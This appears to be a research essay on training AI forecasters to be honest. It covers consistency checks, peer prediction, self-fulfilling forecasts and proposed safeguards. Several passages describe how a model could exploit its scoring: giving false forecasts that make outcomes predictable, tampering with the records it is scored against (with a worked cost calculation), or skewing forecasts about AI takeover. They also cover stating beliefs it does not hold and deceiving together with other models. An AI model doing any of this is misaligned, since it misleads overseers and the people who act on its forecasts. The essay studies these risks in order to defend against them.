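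Forecasters that did well on some checks also tended to have better Brier scores. For the rule above, the correlation between arbitrage violations and Brier scores was 0.92 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on questions made from news. For claims and their negations, it was 0.60 on the forecasting-site questions but −0.36 on the news questions. Stronger models are better at both tasks, which may explain part of the correlation, and the researchers tested only a small selection of models.

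They also released 3,000 consistency checks on questions that resolve by 2028, so developers can compare models years before the answers are known. Chandak and colleagues used these checks to test OpenForecaster. Their main text reports an improvement of 44% on the arbitrage measure and 19% on the frequentist one, but their detailed results show only 15% and 4%. Both sets of figures indicate that the model became somewhat more consistent overall.

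Consistency is a weak test of honesty. Answering 50% to everything passes several of the checks. So does a model that predicts what the record will say, giving a 15% chance that the official took a bribe and an 85% chance that he or she didn't. Training for consistency may not improve accuracy either. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove one kind of contradiction, that kind became rarer, but the forecasts didn't reliably become more accurate or pass other checks more often.

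### Predictable changes of mind

A second method looks at how a model changes its mind. If a forecaster can predict that more thought will raise its estimate from 70% to 80%, it should already say 80%. On average, then, a rational forecaster's current estimate should not predict the direction of its next change. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this into a measure by fitting

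change in belief = β₀ + β₁ × initial belief + error.

The score, β₁, is the slope of a model's change in belief against its initial belief, and it should be about zero. Suppose a model ends at 86% on average when it starts at 80%, and at 14% when it starts at 20%. Its change rises by 0.12 (from −0.06 to +0.06) as its initial belief rises by 0.60, so the score is 0.2, which means the model's reasoning is making it surer of what it already thought.

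The researchers used another model to estimate the probability each answer expressed at its start and at its end. They tested models on forecasting questions, decisions about academic papers, and contested opinions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Models commonly reinforced their initial views in all three areas, and where outcomes existed, a higher score went with less accurate forecasts. The opinions are the most relevant here because many concern values and will never resolve.

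But a model can avoid a bad score without being honest. If it never changes its mind, its score is zero. The score is also zero if the model always ends 10 percentage points higher than it began, although anyone could predict that change. Since the method uses only the beliefs a model states, a model that steadily reports 15% while believing 60% would pass.

### Peer prediction

Peer prediction compares the answers of several models. Qiu and colleagues introduce the idea in a talk by asking how many times a circle of radius 1 turns when it rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3. Most people say three, but the answer is four. Someone who knows this can often guess that others will say three, while someone who says three is unlikely to guess that anyone will say four. An organiser who can't solve the puzzle could therefore find the better solver by asking people to predict each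 other's answers. The puzzle appeared in a US college admissions test in 1982 with the wrong answer in the key, so a model trained on that key would have learned to say three.

In the version that Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used for training, a separate model called the expert does the predicting. It estimates the probability of one model's answer, B, before and after reading another model's answer, A. The first model's reward for A is

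log P(B given A) − log P(B).

If reading A raises the expert's probability for B from 20% to 50%, the reward is log(0.5/0.2) ≈ 0.92. The researchers prove that when all the models start with the same beliefs, honest answers form an equilibrium, so no model gains by lying while the others are honest. They also prove an approximate version for models that start with different beliefs, if the group is large and diverse.

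To test the method, they first trained an eight-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, without using correct answers as labels. This restored most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Having a seven-billion-parameter model judge the answers directly worked less well. These results are encouraging for overseers who know less than the model they are training.

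However, the method worked best on subjects where developers can already check answers. The correlation between scores and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The method also depends on having enough honest participants. In one experiment with four participants, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when two or more participants were deceptive. The method held up better with a much smaller expert, but the researchers have no guarantee that it works against models that deceive together. If every model in the group had learned to predict the record, the method could reward them for doing so.

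The reward also depends on knowledge that other models share. If only one model has noticed signs of an intruder on a network, mentioning those signs won't help the expert predict what the others say. Qiu and colleagues suggest using a group so large and varied that a model can never be sure it is the only one to know something, but they consider this a rule of thumb, not a robust solution.

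## Forecasts that change the outcome or its measurement

A proper scoring rule rewards truthful forecasts only if the forecast has no effect on the event. When people act on a forecast, a model may earn a better score by giving a false forecast that makes the event easier to predict. A model that can act in the world may also be able to change the record that developers score it against, or take control of the scoring.

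### Why a proper score can favour a false forecast

Suppose a model forecasts whether a music festival will sell out, and people buy tickets sooner if they expect it to. If the model announces probability q, the festival sells out with probability

f = 0.2 + 0.6q.

A forecast q is self-consistent if the event has probability q once the forecast is announced. Here that requires q = 0.2 + 0.6q, so the only self-consistent forecast is 50%. As before, the expected Brier loss is the model's squared error, (q − f)², plus f(1 − f), which measures how unpredictable the event is.

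| Announced chance | Actual chance | Loss from error | Loss from unpredictability | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 25% | 35% | 0.01 | 0.2275 | 0.2375 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 65% | 0.01 | 0.2275 | 0.2375 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The one accurate forecast gets the worst score. A forecast of 0% or 100% is wrong by 20 percentage points, but announcing it makes the result more predictable, which improves the score by more than the error worsens it. Both forecasts get the same score, although the organisers would much prefer one to the other.

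Researchers call a forecast that influences its own outcome a performative prediction. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that every strictly proper scoring rule has cases where the only self-consistent forecast, meaning the only one that matches the probabilities it brings about, does not get the best score. In the paper's simulations with five possible outcomes, the distance between the best-scoring forecast and the probabilities it brought about averaged 0.10.

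Some events have several self-consistent forecasts. In one of Oesterheld and colleagues' examples, a newspaper publishes a model's forecast of a bank run, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the published forecast were 10%, 60% or 90%, the chance of a run would match it. But under the example's formula for how the forecast affects that chance, the model gets the best Brier score by announcing that a run is certain, which makes the actual chance 94.6%.

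Arun describes a similar trap in which several AI laboratories ask a forecasting system whether their competitors will stay cautious about releasing new models over the next six months. The system predicts that competition will make most of them speed up. Each laboratory decides it can't slow down alone, so they all speed up and the forecast comes true. A forecast that they would stay cautious might also have come true.

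Other events have no self-consistent forecast. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, imagines a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is over 70%. Some patients have a 90% chance of dying without this care and a 20% chance with it. A forecast of 90% is far too high because it gets them the care, and a forecast of 20% is far too low because it doesn't. The best-scoring forecast is 70%, which is just low enough to deny them the care. Its expected loss is 0.13, compared with 0.42 for a forecast of 71%, which would save most of them.

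### Whether training would teach a model to do this

The incentive matters only if training responds to it, which depends on the method. If developers publish the average of a model's answers about the festival and then train the model with GRPO, without dividing by the standard deviation, all the answers in the group are scored against the same result. None of them gains an advantage from having made that result more predictable. The answers therefore move towards the actual chance, as they would on any other question, and settle at 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues show more generally that training which treats the outcome as fixed at each update can lead to self-consistent forecasts.

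This protects accuracy but doesn't ensure a good outcome. In the bank example, a model whose forecast starts above 60% would drift to 90%, and one that starts below would drift to 10%, so whether the bank was likely to survive would depend on where training happened to start.

Hudson lists several other ways a model could end up exploiting its influence. For example, the model might search for the answer with the best expected score, or developers or customers might keep whichever of many models has scored best. A model could also generalise badly from historical data. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) point out in *Conditioning Predictive Models* that a model trained on past events has never influenced any of them, so its training favours neither taking its own influence into account nor ignoring it.

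Hubinger and colleagues worry most about very capable models that steer the world towards predictability. Such a model would favour stable situations, which may be bad ones. For example, dead people are easier to predict than living ones. Because people wouldn't knowingly carry out a plan with a terrible forecast, the model would have a reason to choose futures that look good to them, even if they aren't. Sometimes a forecast of a bad outcome can still cause it. If a trusted model predicts that share prices will fall, each investor does better by selling, and their combined sales cause the fall.

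No current forecaster has anything like this power. Forethought expects that people would have to trust AI forecasters very highly before the problem became serious, which leaves time to prepare. There is also little good evidence on how much public forecasts change events now. *Price as Focal Point* (2026), a study of prediction markets in politics, notes that donors and journalists respond to polls, debates and market prices at the same time, so researchers have not been able to isolate the effect of the prices. A high price could also help or hurt a candidate, because supporters who think their candidate is certain to win may not vote.

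*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports an experiment in which 201 people chose, over five rounds, between taking two boxes or only the second. The first box always held $1, and the second held $3 only if an "AI" had predicted that the person would take it alone. The system made the same prediction about each person in every round, whatever they did. Its accuracy still rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, because people who were always predicted to take both boxes increasingly did so. Much of this has an ordinary explanation, since the second box was always empty for them and taking it alone paid nothing. But a developer who looked only at the accuracy scores would have thought the forecaster was improving.

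### Changing the record instead of the event

Measurement tampering means altering the evidence that developers use to score a forecast without changing the event itself. A model that predicted an increase in bus passengers might edit the transport authority's figures. Many of the projects described earlier settle questions from news articles, so a model that can publish text could plant a false report without needing access to an official record.

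Tampering reduces a model's expected loss most when the model is uncertain. Suppose a model can make the record show "yes", but its developers catch it 10% of the time and then give it the maximum loss of 1. If it tampers and forecasts 100%, its expected loss is 0.10. An honest forecast of 70% has an expected loss of 0.21, so the model would do better by tampering. If its honest forecast is 95%, the expected loss is 0.0475, and tampering would increase it.

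Developers could block most direct tampering by letting the forecaster search a fixed collection of documents but not send messages, publish text or run programs outside its own computer. They could also use a separate resolver that never sees the forecast. However, many of the most useful models are agents, which need to act. Arun notes that a model used for other work between forecasts would have many more chances to affect the result, and that using it only for forecasts might make it much less useful.

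Restricting what a model can do doesn't fix a poor measure, because a measure can mislead without anyone tampering with it. In another of Arun's examples, developers ask a model which auditing technique will prove best at finding misaligned AI systems, and they plan to test each technique on models deliberately trained to misbehave. The forecaster then has a reason to recommend whatever works on those test models, even if it would miss real misalignment. Developers could instead ask which technique will do best on this test, and the answer could be entirely honest, but they would still need other evidence to decide which technique to use.

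Arun also warns against using forecasts to reward other models. If developers train a second model to receive favorable forecasts of its results in a future audit, they create an incentive for it to learn to fool the audit.

### Keeping control of the reward

Delayed verification requires developers to still control the reward when the outcome is known. Arun considers a model asked to forecast whether AI systems will take over. If the model expects those systems to control its reward after a takeover, it may give the forecast they would reward.

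Training can distort the forecast even if nobody rewards the model after a takeover. Suppose the model thinks there is a 20% chance that AI systems will seize control of its training within a year. Its developers can score the forecast only in the other 80% of cases, and in all of those the correct answer is "no". The model therefore gets the best expected score by reporting 0%. This is an extreme form of the selection problem with questions that don't resolve, because the answer determines whether the developers can score the forecast.

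Arun suggests asking about early warning signs instead, such as whether the safeguards around an AI system will start to fail. Developers could reward those forecasts while they were still in charge. The signs would have to appear well before a takeover, since a reward given today might have little effect on a model that predicted its overseers would lose control next week. Developers would also have to judge for themselves how likely the signs were to lead to a takeover, because they would have no outcomes to train the model to make that estimate.

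### Convincing the model that scoring will happen

A promised score affects a model's answer only if the model expects to receive it. The model in the earlier example, which has a preference for giving high probabilities, exaggerated by b/2, or 2 percentage points, when it expected a score for every answer. If it expects its developers to score only a share s of its answers and give no reward for the rest, it exaggerates by b/(2s), which is 20 points when they score one answer in ten. Without such a preference, the truthful report is best for any share above zero. Arun suggests that occasional rewards might work almost as well as constant ones. This is reasonable if the reward is large compared with the model's other preferences and developers don't grade the remaining answers on how good they look.

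Developers can make the promise more believable by keeping it. They could publish each question with its promised scoring date, then record whether they gave the reward. Keeping to the schedule takes some care. FutureWorld failed to score over a third of its questions on time, though no one intended to break a promise. Arun thinks a reputation for keeping commitments would have other uses, such as helping developers make deals with models that have hidden goals.

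It is uncertain how much a record would help, because a model can't easily check that a record in its prompt is real, and researchers routinely test models with invented situations. Each time researchers promise a score they don't intend to give, any model that learns of this has less reason to believe later promises.

### Preventing forecasts from affecting the outcome

In a backtest, the event has already happened, so the forecast can't influence it. Most of the training projects described so far used backtests, so self-fulfilling forecasts don't affect their results. For live questions, developers can get nearly the same protection by keeping forecasts private until the question resolves. If nobody reads the festival forecast, the model's report doesn't change the chance of a sell-out, and the Brier score is proper again.

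But a private forecast doesn't help the people who wanted it. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a counterfactual oracle, which chooses its answer as if nobody will read it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) explains that the system occasionally hides an answer from its users. Developers score only the hidden answers, and since the model can't tell which those will be, it does best to answer every question as if the answer will be hidden.

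Training a model to forecast what would happen if nobody read its forecast works well for warnings. If a model says that a dam will fail unless someone repairs it, engineers need to know what would happen without the warning so that they can prevent it. The method works less well for a festival whose ticket sales depend on the forecast. Suppose the festival would have a 30% chance of selling out with no forecast, and publishing a forecast of *p* makes the chance 0.2 + 0.6*p*. The model learns to report 30%, but publishing that number raises the chance to 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 38%. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that such an answer describes a world where nobody has read the forecast, which is not the world its readers are in.

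Another difficulty, according to Hubinger and colleagues, is that people rarely ignore a powerful forecaster, so a model told to imagine that they did may look for a strange explanation, such as a deceptive AI having taken over. Hiding randomly chosen answers makes the situation less suspicious. But people may still read forecasts from other AI systems that reason similarly, so hiding one model's answer might not remove its influence entirely.

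Armstrong and O'Rourke also proposed limiting how much information an answer can contain. That makes it harder for a model to persuade its readers, but it wouldn't solve the festival problem, where a single "yes" or "no" is enough to change the result.

Another approach is to score only questions that the forecast can't influence, such as tomorrow's weather. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) mentions Covid forecasts over periods so short that new health measures would hardly affect the outcome. But developers already have too many short-term questions, and a model trained this way could still behave differently on questions it can influence.

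#### Asking about each possible response

If a forecast affects events only through people's decisions, developers can ask the AI what would happen after each decision. The hospital would ask for the chance of death with extra care and the chance without it. The honest answers, 20% and 90%, stay correct whatever the doctors decide.

Developers can check only the forecast for the decision that people make. If the model answers honestly, the doctors give the extra care and the model's expected loss is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If it falsely claims that the care would raise the chance of death above 90%, the doctors withhold it. The model's honest forecast for patients without care then has an expected loss of only 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and developers can't check the false forecast because no patient receives the care.

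Hudson uses two forecasters and scores each one by how much it beats the other. Persuading the doctors to choose the more predictable option would help both equally, so neither would gain an advantage. In a small simulation with eight possible actions, models trained this way made more accurate predictions across all the actions than models trained without the competition, whose accuracy fell sharply after an early rise. Without the competition, the decision-maker's gains also levelled off. The proof assumes that the forecasters know the same facts, and nobody has yet shown that the method works on real decisions.

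#### Scoring only the error

Boeken and colleagues also propose removing the part of the score that rewards predictability. If a model gives the same forecast q for n similar events and a share p̂ of them happen, its loss is

(p̂ − q)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1).

On average this equals (q − f)², the loss from error alone. For the festival, it is 0 for a forecast of 50% and 0.04 for 0% or 100%, so the self-consistent forecast now has the lowest loss. The formula requires at least two comparable events with the same forecast, so it would suit a company that forecasts sales for hundreds of similar concerts but can't be used for a presidential election.

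Adjusting the scoring rule for single events is less promising. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for yes/no questions, some proper rules make the best report almost self-consistent if the forecast's influence on the outcome has a known limit. But these rules penalize the same error far more at some probabilities than at others, and with three or more outcomes, no proper rule can guarantee that the best report will be almost self-consistent.

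### Whether a forecaster is safer than an agent

Some researchers hope to avoid many of these dangers by building AI systems that only answer questions. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a system that learns from a fixed set of data and estimates how likely statements are to be true. It could predict the effects of its own answers, but its training would never reward it for them. The proposal would also bar developers from choosing between versions of the model by how well each version's published forecasts turned out, though they could record those outcomes as ordinary facts for training a later model.

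This rule allows backtests but excludes the most direct kind of delayed verification, in which developers publish a model's forecast, wait, and reward that model according to what happened.

The safety argument is that causing serious harm through answers alone would take many coordinated errors, that few possible models would make them, and that nothing in training would favor those models. Bengio and colleagues prove that the chance of getting a dangerous model is at most C × R, where R is the largest share of dangerous models among those with about the same training loss, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. This bound is reassuring only if C × R is small. They argue that both values are small but have not measured them. The proof also doesn't cover people who misuse an honest forecaster or build an agent around it.

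A forecaster's readers act on its forecasts, so a system with no tools can still start a bank run if enough depositors trust it. Bengio and colleagues accept this. When several forecasts would each come true if published, they would use separate software to choose between them, with rules that people can inspect. Heitzig thinks that any such choice is a kind of action. If laboratories ask whether their rivals will race or stay cautious, a system that chooses one of those forecasts helps to decide which happens.

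Heitzig would instead have the system give a range, set by a mathematical rule so that the system can't choose it. In simple cases, the range runs from the probability with no forecast to the self-consistent forecast that people would reach by asking repeatedly. For the festival, that would be 30% to 50%. But proper scoring rules don't work well for ranges, so developers would still have to train the model on single probabilities and calculate the range afterwards. For the laboratories, an honest range might be so wide that they would learn little from it about what their competitors would do.

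An agent can influence events in all the ways a forecaster can, and it can also edit records, plant evidence and interfere with its own scoring. Removing its ability to act therefore makes it safer, although its forecasts can still influence events if people believe them.
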